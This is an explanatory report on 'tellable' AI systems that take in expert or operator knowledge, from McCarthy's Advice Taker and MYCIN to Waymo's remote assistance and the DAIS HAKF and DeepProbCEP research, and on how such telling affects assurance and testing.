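# Tellable AI: how human experts give knowledge to learning systems, and what that does to assurance

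## What it means to tell a learning system something, and what assurance requires

A tellable AI system takes in knowledge or corrections from the people who work with it and changes its behaviour accordingly. In most machine learning, developers instead gather many examples with the right answer attached, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit them. When a doctor states a rule or a supervisor points out a mistake, a tellable system uses that information without needing thousands of new examples. The idea is almost as old as artificial intelligence. A long-standing difficulty is that once somebody has told a system something, the system in use may no longer be the one its makers tested.

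An incident in Austin, Texas, shows telling in its simplest form. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the robotaxi passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The board had not determined a probable cause when it published the report in March.

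The reply worked as a correction. A person gave the software a false answer to a question it had not settled for itself, and the car drove on. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how such exchanges should go, using the example of a car that reaches roadworks with an unusual row of cones and an agent who confirms which lane the cones close. Agents can also propose a path. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the driving system "can decide to use or reject" what agents send. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Designers choose whether a system treats a person's statement as settled fact or as one more piece of evidence, and that choice matters most when the person is wrong.

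*Tellability* is the capacity of a system to take in knowledge or corrections from people and act on them. The word comes from research on military teams of people and machines. *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) pairs it with explainability, the flow of information from the system to people. *Knowledge injection* means any method that puts human knowledge into a learning system other than by adding ordinary labelled examples. It includes work that engineers do once, long before anyone uses the system. An *operator*, such as the Austin agent, is a person who uses or supervises a system in service. A *domain expert* knows the subject matter but need not know machine learning. Both can contribute most under *sparse data*, when there are too few relevant examples for a system to learn a task from them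 alone.

An *explanation* is an account of why the system gave a particular output. *Transparency* is information about how a system works, what it was given and where its limits lie. A manufacturer can publish its training data and error rates and still not know why the system labelled one picture of a bus as a lorry. *Explainability*, assurance guidance from the University of York, lists several uses for explanations, including "explain to correct", which helps a person who wants to tell the system something, and "explain to justify", which helps whoever has to approve the result. That approval depends on *assurance*, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use.

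### The Advice Taker and the knowledge acquisition problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a tellable machine before anyone could build one. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) described the Advice Taker, a program that would store what people told it as sentences in formal logic and deduce their immediate consequences. People would improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", while knowing little or nothing about how it worked inside. McCarthy had presented the idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. In an MIT progress report, he and Minsky mention the language for symbolic expressions that he planned to write the program in.

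McCarthy argued that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. A checkers program of the time could adjust the weight it gave to various features of a position, but no existing scheme could discover a principle as abstract as "the opposition" in that game. He reasoned that a machine needs a simple way to represent an abstraction in order to discover it, and language was the only way he knew to express abstractions. He also preferred statements to commands. Commands run faster, but a statement can use information already in the program, depends less on the order in which it is given, and has logical consequences that the instructor never spelled out. Those consequences are also a problem for assurance, because a person who adds a sentence cannot tell all its effects from the sentence alone.

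Expert systems, which flourished in the 1980s, came closest to the proposal. They kept a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules, separate from the program that reasoned with them, so people could add a rule without changing the rest. One of them, MYCIN, identified the bacteria behind an infection and recommended antibiotics. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let a physician correct MYCIN without going through a programmer.

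Davis demonstrated it on one patient. MYCIN had listed *Pseudomonas* among the likely causes, and the expert said that this was wrong and that two other bacteria were missing. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which had applied only because MYCIN had found no category for the organism. The expert replied that the category should have been Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. No existing rule reached that conclusion in this case, so TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for a new one. The expert typed it in English and corrected the program's faulty interpretation clause by clause. On a second run, all three errors were gone, because the new rule blocked the *Pseudomonas* rule and triggered another that added the two missing bacteria.

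The exchange was designed to begin with explanation because experts have to see what a program used before they can tell what it lacks. TEIRESIAS also stored the new rule's *provenance*, a record of who supplied it, when, and on what grounds. Davis wanted this record because MYCIN's own experts had sometimes been unable to make sense of an old rule. The demonstration is weak evidence that telling works, since Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, the program's log names him as the expert, and the second run covered only this patient. He also assumed that the reasoning machinery was sound and that the expert could follow it. Those assumptions are reasonable for a chain of if–then rules but not for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers with no individual meaning.

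Getting knowledge out of experts proved harder than storing it. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, attributed this to the nature of expertise, which consists largely of good guesses and good practice. He wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." The remedy was a "knowledge engineer", who worked through many specific cases with the expert and turned the answers into rules. Engineers used this method to build PUFF, which diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. They extracted its 55 rules from 100 cases, in less than 50 hours with one specialist, who was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps and inconsistencies in the rules.

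PUFF had a narrow task and a willing expert. In larger projects, the effort of getting knowledge from experts into a system became notorious as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a retrospective on the website of the computer scientist Tom Gruber, blames the bottleneck for the failure of expert systems to take over business computing, saying that companies chose databases because tables of facts are far easier to build and maintain. Gruber wrote his doctoral thesis on the bottleneck and may overrate it, but maintaining what experts have told a system does take real work. His solution was a program that watched experts work on a case and then asked them to justify their decisions. *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, a 1995 paper on an agent that learned from a tutor's instructions, concludes that outside the laboratory such agents would also have to refine what their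 instructors had told them, based on how well it worked.

### Where knowledge can enter

The only sensible place to put new knowledge in MYCIN was its store of rules, whereas a modern learning system has at least six places. The table uses the school bus as its example. "Weights" are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

| Where knowledge enters | What a person might supply | What has to happen next |
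|---|---|---|
| Training labels | A rule that labels every stored scene with an extended stop arm as "stop" | Training on the new labels |
| Training objective | A penalty whenever the model's output would take the car past a stop arm | Training with the penalty |
| Model structure | A stage that must predict "stop arm out" before the model chooses a manoeuvre | Redesign, then training |
| Stored weights | A direct change to the numbers behind one wrong association | A calculated edit, without full retraining |
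| Rules or text read at run time | A standing instruction about school buses, or an agent's answer | Nothing: it works at the next reading |
| Output | A check that blocks "proceed" while a stop arm is out | Installation of the check |

Some real methods fall into more than one row. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems in which people and models make decisions together, describes some that let a person correct the facts or rules behind an inference. In another design, the model retrieves supporting facts from a bank of stored items, and the system is updated by adding the person's correction to the bank. The survey also covers methods in which the person corrects the model's explanation and training then adjusts the weights to fit, so knowledge that arrives as a comment on an output ends up in the weights.

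Where knowledge enters the system affects how faithfully the system follows it. Training weakens the knowledge, because a penalty competes with everything else in the objective, and the finished model may still break the rule occasionally. Developers can at least test the fixed model before release. An instruction given at run time takes effect immediately, but often after testing has finished, and a language model may misread it much as TEIRESIAS misread its expert. A check on the output enforces the rule whatever the model does, provided the check receives correct information. If the stop-arm detector misses the arm, the check will not stop the car.

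### How knowledge can replace data

A small result from learning theory shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a learner has to choose a rule for sorting cases into yes and no from a finite list H of candidates, one of which is exactly right. It receives m examples, drawn independently from the same source as future cases, and picks any rule that agrees with all of them. That rule might fit the examples by luck and then be wrong on more than a fraction ε of future cases.

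One such bad rule agrees with a single random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). If the learner is to run a risk of no more than δ, solving for m gives:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Suppose there are 20 yes/no features and the candidate rules are conjunctions, such as "feature 3 is present and feature 8 is absent". A conjunction can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 candidates, about 3.5 billion. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is about 500 examples. If an expert correctly says that only five of the features matter, 3^5, or 243, candidates remain, and about 170 examples suffice. Each feature the expert eliminates lowers the bound by about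 22 examples.

These are worst-case figures, and a learner often needs fewer examples. They also do not apply to neural networks, which do not choose from a short list of rules. More generally, though, examples work by eliminating candidates, and an expert can eliminate a great many of them in one sentence.

The expert's sentence may be false. Suppose the true answer is "yes" exactly when features 1, 2 and 6 are all present, and each feature is present in half of all cases, independently of the others. If the expert rules out feature 6, the true rule is removed from the learner's list. In the quarter of cases where features 1 and 2 are both present, the answer depends on feature 6, so no remaining rule is right more than half the time. Every remaining rule therefore errs in at least 12.5 per cent of all cases, however many examples the learner has.

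Clean data can at least expose the expert's mistake. By the same bound, 68 examples give a 95 per cent chance that no rule on the shortened list fits them all. If the learner reports this failure, the expert has a reason to reconsider. With only a dozen examples, some wrong rule may well fit every one. If the labels contain errors, the learner has to tolerate a few contradictions, so evidence against the expert can be mistaken for noise. Telling therefore helps most when data are sparse, which is also when a false statement is hardest to notice.

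### The assurance case and the configuration it covers

Somebody still has to decide whether the resulting system is fit for use. The usual way to do this is with an *assurance case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a given version of a system is acceptable for a given use. For the robotaxi, the main claim might be that it stops for school buses with active signals in Austin. Narrower claims, each needing its own evidence, would support it: for example, that the cameras pick out stop arms in poor light, or that a wrong answer from a remote agent does not send the car past a bus.

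*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, divides assurance evidence into two kinds. Process evidence covers how the developers built the system and whether they followed their own procedures. Product evidence is about the system itself and comes mainly from tests. Dstl also wants assessors to try to make the system misbehave, and warns that if they find no negative evidence, they probably haven't looked hard enough. Engineers can trace a high-level requirement for conventional software down to particular pieces of code and test those. In machine learning, much of the requirement is expressed only roughly, through the training data, so the evidence fits together less well.

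Test evidence applies to a *configuration*, meaning the exact model, rules, settings and instructions in force when a system runs. Dstl notes, in discussing computing hardware, that testing mostly gives confidence in one specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and that changing any of them calls for more testing. Telling a system something deliberately changes its configuration. Rule 383, which Davis added to MYCIN, corrected the diagnosis for one patient, but it then applied to every later patient, and the second run provided no evidence about them. Developers can sometimes argue that old results still hold because a change cannot affect the behaviour in question. That argument is feasible for a few dozen rules whose connections an engineer can list, but much harder to make for an edit to a neural network's weights.

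Waymo's school-bus problem shows how long the question can stay open after a change. By the NTSB's account, the company notified the US road safety regulator in December 2025 of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The update created a new configuration, and the case for it needed new evidence. In November 2026 the regulator opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) describes it as an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In the January incident, the false fact came from a person, so tests of the driving software alone could have missed the failure. If operators can tell a system things, its tests have to include what they might say.

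### Why testing still needs data

Dstl calls it difficult to decide how many tests are enough, but the minimum can be calculated exactly for one simple kind of claim. A system that fails in a fraction p of cases has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests without a failure. To support the claim that p is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, n must be large enough that a system with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass every test no more than 5 per cent of the time. The smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05 is 299. If the system fails one test, the minimum rises to 473 tests in total. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, with the same confidence, takes 2,995 tests without a failure.

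This calculation does not depend on how the developers built the system. An expert who cuts the training examples from 500 to 170 does not change the 299 tests required. The learning bound also guarantees an error rate of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only if the expert was right and the true rule is still on the list. Fifty-nine tests without a failure support the same claim without relying on the expert. PUFF's engineers, for example, built its rules from 100 cases and then needed 150 fresh ones for validation. On those, the program agreed with the expert between roughly 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match they required. Even a perfect score on 150 cases would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about 2 per cent.

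The tests also have to be independent and representative of the intended use. Driving past the same parked bus 299 times does not count as 299 independent tests. This is a serious obstacle for rare events, because the shortage of examples that made telling attractive also leaves few test cases. Simulation can supply more, but Dstl points out that the developers then have to show that the simulator resembles the place where the system will work. The count also applies to only one configuration. If an operator adds a rule after test 200, the first 200 results describe the earlier system, and someone has to either argue that they still apply or rerun the tests.

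Some knowledge can reduce the assurance burden, depending on where it enters the system. Dstl notes that if engineers can place great confidence in a conventional monitor around an AI component, they may need less confidence in the component itself. Such a monitor could be a short check that blocks "proceed" while a stop arm is out, which an engineer can read line by line and perhaps prove correct. Testing then shifts towards the detector that feeds the check. Engineers still need some confidence in the driving model, because a taxi is of little use if it spends most of its time in a safe stop.

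## A military monitoring system that analysts can instruct: Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion

Researchers coined the term "tellability" for analysts who would be using other people's equipment under time pressure. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the work through DAIS ITA (the Distributed Analytics and Information Science International Technology Alliance), a five-year programme involving universities, companies and government laboratories. The programme studied fast-changing operations by military coalitions at the edge of a network, where computing power and communications are limited. In such an operation, a British analyst might have to rely on a partner's camera and on a classifier that nobody in her unit has used before.

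Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion, or HAKF, is the programme's design for such teams. People and software services work on a shared body of knowledge, and information flows both ways. Explainability should raise users' confidence in the software, and tellability should improve the software's performance by adding users' local knowledge. Braines and colleagues expected the combination to measurably affect decisions.

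The part of that hypothesis about confidence needs care, because confidence is useful only when it is warranted. A good explanation of a bad classifier should lower users' confidence. Braines and colleagues also set a better target, which is for users to quickly calibrate their trust by spotting flaws in the system's reasoning and noticing when it is unsure. The claim about performance is easier to test. Researchers can let some users give the system knowledge, prevent others from doing so, and compare the results.

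Braines and colleagues concede that a model trained for the exact situation and data feeds would be technically superior, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could retrain a model during a short operation or predict the situation well enough to do so beforehand. They therefore used generic, pre-trained models unchanged and let people tell the system to handle the outputs differently. In his doctoral thesis, *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion* (2024), Braines adds that the work predates ChatGPT and that more general models might let people build custom capabilities faster. Operators can now instruct a language-model agent in ordinary sentences, which makes telling easier but doesn't ensure that what they say is right.

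### Telling a camera what is normal

The Cogni-sketch software implements the design. It runs in a web browser and gives users a canvas, like a whiteboard, where they place items and draw links between them. Each item can have a type, such as "person" or "event", from a palette that users can extend. The software stores the items and links in a knowledge graph, which software services can also read and write. DAIS's *Cogni-Sketch*, a summary for defence readers, rates the software at technology readiness level 3 to 4 out of 9, the levels for technologies that have worked in a laboratory but not yet in the field.

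In one example from Braines and colleagues, a user drags the feed from a British camera labelled "Nightclub" onto the canvas and drops an activity classifier onto it. The classifier is a neural network trained on a general collection of activity videos, whose categories have little to do with security work. The canvas shows each activity it detects and how often, and "shotput" and "hammer throw" keep coming up. The user marks both as regular, and from then on the services that use the classifier's output ignore them.

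The user can make this correction without training data or a programmer, but it hides the classifier's mistakes without fixing them. Whether that is safe depends on what else the network gives the same labels to. Suppose it gives one of the two labels to 60 per cent of clips of ordinary dancing and to 30 per cent of clips of a fight. Ignoring both labels removes most of the dancing clips, but 30 per cent of the fight clips will never reach the other services, whatever rules those services apply. If the network labels a thrown chair "hammer throw" nine times in ten, the camera would be almost useless for detecting thrown chairs.

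The classifier comes with a tool that highlights the parts of the picture and sound that most influenced a label, so the user could check, for example, that dancers' arms account for the hammer throw labels before hiding them. But the user can only check past clips, and the instruction to hide a label applies to future ones. Braines and colleagues note that the usual background labels may differ between night and day, or between a crowded room and a sparse one. A class that a user marks as regular on a quiet afternoon may not be regular at midnight. A setting that ignored hammer throws only up to their usual frequency at that hour would lose less information.

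Users can also define new events from ones the software already detects. A second example defines an improvised bomb explosion in terms of simple sounds, such as a bang and a siren, with limits on their timing and location. The user draws the definition as linked items, and the software turns the drawing into ProbLog, a programming language whose logical statements can carry probabilities. Some of the same researchers also built DeepProbCEP, which uses experts' event rules to train the neural network itself.

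Braines tried the drawing method live at home with a webcam during the Covid-19 restrictions. He defined "breakfast" as the appearance of a person, a piece of fruit and a cup, ending when the person left. His account gives the permitted interval as 20 seconds in one passage and 5 in another. The difference matters little in this test, but with the wrong interval in a bomb definition, the system could miss real attacks or join unrelated noises. An assessor would need the rule the system was actually running, because a description of the rule might differ from it.

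### A new rule in the middle of an attack

A longer demonstration shows a rule being added to the system while events are under way. Braines and his collaborators set it in NATO's fictional city of Anglova, where somebody is attacking a fictional community, the Capulets. Four services monitor the city. One analyses CCTV video and audio together, another processes social-media posts, a third detects particular sounds, and the fourth applies logical rules to combine separate reports into larger events.

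The CCTV service starts by reporting an active shooter. It supplies the recording and highlights what most influenced the result, including the shooter's arm and the gunshots on the sound trace. It also attaches an opinion in the sense of subjective logic, a form of probability that represents lack of evidence separately from disbelief. An opinion consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d, and uncertainty u, which represents the lack of evidence either way.

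The Anglovan authorities run this sensor and the analyst is British, so the software discounts the report to 80 per cent. Under the usual discounting method for such opinions, a trust level t turns (b, d, u) into:

(tb, td, 1 − t(b + d))

A report of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) becomes (0.56, 0.08, 0.36). The analyst is now less sure that there is a shooter, but no surer that there isn't one. Cogni-sketch stores the original opinion, the discounted one and the reason for the difference, so anyone who disagrees with the discount can go back to the original. A person also told the system the 80 per cent figure. The figure depends only on nationality, so an excellent Anglovan camera and a poor one get the same discount.

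After seeing the shooting, the analyst suspects that violence is escalating. The analyst has neither the time nor the data to train a model on that suspicion, so they write a new rule on the canvas and link it to the configuration of the rule-based service. The rule takes effect immediately. When the social-media service later reports threats of violence, the rule-based service combines them with the shooting and declares a new situation, "Violence in Anglova city", which it rates as likely, with low confidence. The sound sensor then detects an explosion, and the confidence rises.

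Giving HAKF a rule takes more technical skill than one might expect of an analyst. The rule is written in formal logic or source code, and Braines expected it to come from an operator who maintains the services and knows how to configure them. HAKF could in principle generate the code from a higher-level statement, but nobody built that feature for the demonstration. The Anglova analyst also can't check how the software interpreted the rule, which Davis did with TEIRESIAS.

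The new rule takes effect with very little checking. Cogni-sketch lets the owner of a canvas accept or reject proposed additions from independent services and other users, and Braines concluded from the demonstration that this mechanism is essential. But it covers only additions from others, so the owner's own rule does not pass through it. For the demonstration, Braines set the software to accept even these proposals automatically so that one service could trigger the next.

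Cogni-sketch stores the author of each item, and an optional log of changes lets users undo a step or replay how the canvas developed. These records help people find a bad rule only after it has had an effect. The discount doesn't catch a bad rule either, because it depends on who runs a service. The British side ran the rule-based service, so the service's conclusion kept its full weight, even though it rested on a rule that one person had just written on a hunch.

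The rising confidence needs checking too. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 per cent probability that a campaign of violence is under way, and that a shooting, a burst of threats and an explosion are each three times as likely during a campaign as otherwise. If the three reports are independent, they raise the probability to 75 per cent. But the threats may be angry reactions to the shooting, and the "explosion" may be the same gunfire picked up by another sensor. In that case there is only one piece of evidence, and the probability should be 25 per cent. A rule that links events because they happen close together is likely to collect such duplicates.

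Some checks would be easy, because a rule of this kind is short and readable. The software could run it over the previous month's reports and show how many alarms it would have raised. This would expose a rule that raises an alarm every Saturday night, but it would be a much weaker test of whether the rule detects real attacks, because the previous month probably contained few or none. A second person could also read the rule, and it could expire at the end of the shift unless somebody renewed it.

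### What the evaluations measured

Early in the research, Braines helped run a one-day workshop on what AI might do for the armed forces over the following 20 years. Of the 19 participants, nine were serving officers in the British Army and Navy, three were government scientific advisers, and the rest came from industry. Each of three teams invented a typical user: a corporal who maintains equipment, a staff officer, and the commander of a joint operation. Their ideas included an agent that acts as a "digital conscience" and one that trains with a soldier and stays with them throughout their career. They also saw the need for a fallback in case an agent failed after its user had come to depend on it.

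Most of the ideas from the workshop concerned general-purpose assistants that could exchange information about a situation with their users, which encouraged Braines to develop HAKF. The participants also expected that an explanation would always be possible, although the technical specialists in the room knew otherwise. A workshop like this can show what a small group of officers would like to have, but not whether their knowledge would improve a machine's output.

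The Anglova demonstration tested whether engineers could connect existing services to Cogni-sketch quickly, and they did so in a few days. But the connected services worked only on that test data, and the team had prepared the events in advance, so the data already contained a suitable threat for the new rule. Braines collected no quantitative results, and in the webcam trial he was developer, builder and user at once.

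In a three-month pilot, a professional analyst of open-source intelligence (information from publicly available sources) used the software for a real investigation. The analyst worked with it on 19 days, usually for about 20 minutes at a time, though seven sessions lasted up to four hours. The resulting graph had 201 items and 235 links. By adding nine types to the palette, including markers for open questions, the analyst also told the system what kinds of things it should be able to represent.

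The pilot made little use of software services, so this telling could do little to improve machine performance. The analyst benefited most, finding that arranging items freely made it easier to remember where they were. Braines kept changing the software in response to the analyst's requests, and added a tool for laying a narrative over parts of the graph. The pilot is good evidence that one expert found Cogni-sketch useful and could adapt it. But because the software kept changing, the findings do not describe any single version.

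The most formal test took place between January and March 2022. Twelve people from IBM Research UK and Cardiff University, none of them an expert analyst or a previous user of Cogni-sketch, each had two hours to investigate tweets about masks from July 2021. They had to explain a surge in discussion on 5 July and trace its causes through the rest of the month. The software logged 7,575 actions. Every participant built a graph and wrote at least one narrative, and most kept gathering and organising material after writing their first. This fitted Braines's hypothesis that people could do these tasks in any order. He deliberately did not judge whether the participants' answers were right.

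Participants then completed the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey that gives a score from 0 to 100, with 68 as the usual average. Cogni-sketch averaged 72.1, which Braines classes as good. Individual scores ranged from 45 to 85. With only twelve scores, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 65 to 79, so the software may be no more usable than average. The participants came from Braines's employer and his university, which may have led them to give higher scores than strangers would.

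None of these exercises measured whether telling improves a machine's performance. The twelve-person experiment had no comparison group, and its services mainly searched, charted and scored tweets. In 2020, Braines and colleagues planned to test the effects on confidence, performance and decisions with a large online group and a smaller group of specialists. The thesis leaves explicit tests of performance improvement to future work, and DAIS names testing the software's value to different teams as the next step.

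In the missing experiment, analysts would watch the same recorded operation, but only half of them could add rules. The researchers would measure the attacks detected, the false alarms and the time taken. They would also have to vary the explanations separately to tell whether a gain came from the rules or the explanations.

### Whether operators' knowledge helps

Research outside DAIS has come closer to testing this. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had people play a cooperative cooking game with an AI teammate. In some versions, the teammate chose its actions using a decision tree, a branching set of if–then choices. Some players could rewrite the tree, and their teams improved more over repeated rounds than teams whose players could read the tree but not change it.

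That is a measured gain from telling, but teams did even better with a neural-network teammate that nobody could edit. The editable policy had to be simple enough for players to rewrite, which put it at a disadvantage that their changes did not overcome. All the learned teammates did worse than a simple cooperative strategy that the researchers had written by hand. That strategy also consisted of human knowledge, but the researchers had supplied it before the game began, when they had time to think.

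Companies that forecast demand have long relied on this kind of telling. A computer predicts next month's sales of a product from past sales, and a planner adjusts the figure for something past sales do not reflect, such as a coming promotion. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared the original forecasts, the adjusted ones and the eventual sales at several companies. At most of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

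A little algebra shows what a useful adjustment requires. Let e be the error in the computer's forecast, meaning actual sales minus the forecast, and let a be the planner's adjustment. The remaining error is e − a, and its average square is:

E[(e − a)²] = E[e²] − 2E[ea] + E[a²]

On this measure, adjustments help only if 2E[ea] is greater than E[a²]. If a planner's adjustments average zero and are unrelated to the error, E[ea] is zero and the adjustments make the forecasts worse by E[a²]. An adjustment in the right direction can still make the forecast worse if it is too large. If the forecast is 100 and sales turn out to be 110, any revised figure between 100 and 120 is an improvement, but a planner who correctly expects a rise and enters 125 has made the forecast worse.

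The pattern in the companies may arise because planners need a definite reason to make a large change but can make a small one out of habit. The same distinction applies in Anglova. An analyst who knows that a march will pass the camera at six o'clock adds a fact that the sensors cannot supply, while one who suspects that violence is escalating is relying on a report that the system already has. The analyst's experience of how attacks develop may still make the resulting rule valuable, but the case for it is weaker than the phrase "local knowledge" implies.

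Planners get new sales figures every month, so a company can find out whose adjustments help and which kinds to discourage. The military analyst gets much less feedback, because attacks are rare and an alarm with no attack after it may have been false or may have led somebody to prevent one. Cogni-sketch's records would let a military unit score each rule and its author, but with only a few alarms a year, the unit would need a long time to tell whether a rule was good or just lucky.

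## Detecting rare events with expert rules and a neural network: DeepProbCEP and the DARPA programmes

The analyst in Anglova wrote a rule over the outputs of classifiers that others had already trained. Often no such classifier exists. A unit that wants to detect shootings through street microphones may have no network that recognises gunshots in their audio, and shootings are too rare to supply many training examples. Researchers in the same DAIS programme built DeepProbCEP for this situation. An expert still writes a rule, but the rule also helps to train the network that recognises the sounds. In *Coalition situational understanding via explainable neuro-symbolic reasoning and learning*, Preece, Braines and colleagues (2021) say they combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning because examples are scarce.

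"CEP" stands for complex event processing, which means detecting a large event from a pattern of smaller ones. *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing* (Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a shooting, which begins with several gunshots and ends when sirens show that the authorities have arrived. People can't practically label the sound in every second of a long recording, but they can fairly easily mark when a shooting started and stopped. DeepProbCEP therefore learns from labels on the large events only. It is a *neuro-symbolic system*, which combines a neural network with explicit logical rules.

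### From a second of sound to the probability of an event

Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream*, describe software that cuts a recording into one-second clips. An existing feature extractor turns each clip into 128 numbers. A small neural network uses these numbers to assign probabilities, which add up to 1, to ten sounds, such as a siren, a dog's bark or a gunshot.

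The next step applies the expert's rule, for example that a shooting is under way if two gunshots occur within five seconds. This step uses DeepProbLog, a programming language that adds neural networks to ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language used for Cogni-sketch's event definitions. DeepProbLog finds the combinations of sounds that would satisfy the rule and converts them into additions and multiplications that give the probability of a shooting.

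DeepProbLog can also use this calculation to train the neural network. Training requires a gradient, a set of numbers showing how much the error would change if each quantity changed slightly. Because the rule has become ordinary arithmetic, DeepProbLog can compute the gradient through it and pass the result back to the network.

Suppose the rule says that a shooting begins when two successive clips are both gunshots, and the network gives them probabilities p1 and p2 of being gunshots. The probability of the event is

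P = p1 × p2

With p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.3, P is 0.27. If the training label says that a shooting did begin, the usual measure of error is L = −ln P, which is zero when P is 1 and grows as P falls. The gradient for each clip is

∂L/∂p1 = −1/p1 ≈ −1.1 and ∂L/∂p2 = −1/p2 ≈ −3.3

Both numbers are negative, so raising either probability reduces the error. The second clip gets three times as strong a push as the first because the network had already nearly recognised the first gunshot. Since −ln(p1p2) equals −ln p1 − ln p2, the rule and a single label on the event give the same total error as labelling both clips "gunshot" by hand.

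If the label is "no shooting began", the error is −ln(1 − P). The gradients become p2/(1 − P), about 0.41, for the first clip and p1/(1 − P), about 1.23, for the second. Training now lowers both probabilities, but mostly that of the second clip, which the network already rated less likely to be a gunshot.

A looser rule gives a vaguer signal. Suppose the rule requires a gunshot in the third of three clips and in at least one of the other two. Then P = p3 × [1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)]. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three clips, P rises by 0.81 per unit of p2 but only 0.36 per unit of p1. If the first clip was the real gunshot and the second was a slammed door, this example mainly teaches the network that slammed doors are gunshots, and other examples have to correct the mistake.

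The same mechanism makes a false rule more harmful than it was in HAKF. Suppose the expert says that the two gunshots must be in successive clips, when in real shootings they are often several seconds apart. For each shooting that breaks the rule, training pushes the network to classify the clip just before the last shot as a gunshot. Deleting the rule afterwards does not remove the mistake, because it is now in the network's weights. In Anglova, the classifiers never changed, so deleting a bad rule would have restored the earlier behaviour.

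### The Urban Sounds experiments

Roig Vilamala and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on Urban Sounds 8K, a public collection of more than eight thousand short recordings in ten classes. They shuffled the recordings into a long stream. Two occurrences of the same sound within a set window of between two and five seconds marked the start or end of a complex event. They trained on nine tenths of the collection, tested on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until each tenth had served as the test. They trained each system for ten passes, with 750 training points in each.

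The comparison system replaced the rule with more neural layers, so it had to learn the pattern and the sounds together. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Measure | System | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | With the rule | 51.8 | 41.7 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Patterns | Neural network only | 18.4 | 20.3 | 22.9 | 19.3 |
| Individual sounds | With the rule | 64.3 | 59.6 | 61.6 | 60.8 |
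| Individual sounds | Neural network only | 7.3 | 11.6 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

The rule made the system two to three times as accurate at recognising patterns. With the rule, the network also learned to recognise individual sounds about 60 per cent of the time, although nobody had labelled them. But the system still got the pattern wrong in about half of cases or more, which is far too often for a security system.

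The gap in sound accuracy is less informative than it looks, because nothing in the comparison system tied a particular output to sirens or to barking. If that network had separated the ten sounds perfectly but put them in an arbitrary order, it would still have scored 10 per cent on average. The comparison on patterns is fairer, but the baseline was weak. Roig Vilamala and colleagues put random guessing at about 10 per cent, so the purely neural system had learned little. It was a simple feedforward network with no memory designed for sequences. A reviewer suggested recurrent networks, which have such a memory, but the paper leaves them to later work.

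The experiment also used only one amount of training data. It shows that the rule helped at that amount, but not how many more examples a network would need to perform as well without the rule.

The 2021 experiments used a balanced set of 1,000 training points, and an event occurred when the latest sound in the window repeated an earlier one. Accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 86.6 per cent for a window of two clips, 76.5 for three, 70.7 for four and 64.0 for five. Roig Vilamala and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of sounds in the window, since the network can get each one wrong. The figures are much higher than in 2020, but the data and the training procedure had changed, so the difference does not measure an improvement in the method.

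Real labels contain mistakes, so the researchers also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. With 20 per cent noise, accuracy barely fell. At 40 per cent and above, some runs still trained correctly while others did much worse. Random errors are the easiest to tolerate because they partly cancel out, whereas an annotator who always mistakes fireworks for gunfire makes the same error every time.

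The researchers generated the labels by applying the same pattern that they gave the system as its rule, so the expert's rule was always correct in these experiments. Accuracy on a shuffled stream is also a poor measure of how well a system detects rare events. Shootings might be months apart at a real microphone, and a detector that raised a false alarm in one second out of every thousand would produce about 86 false alarms a day.

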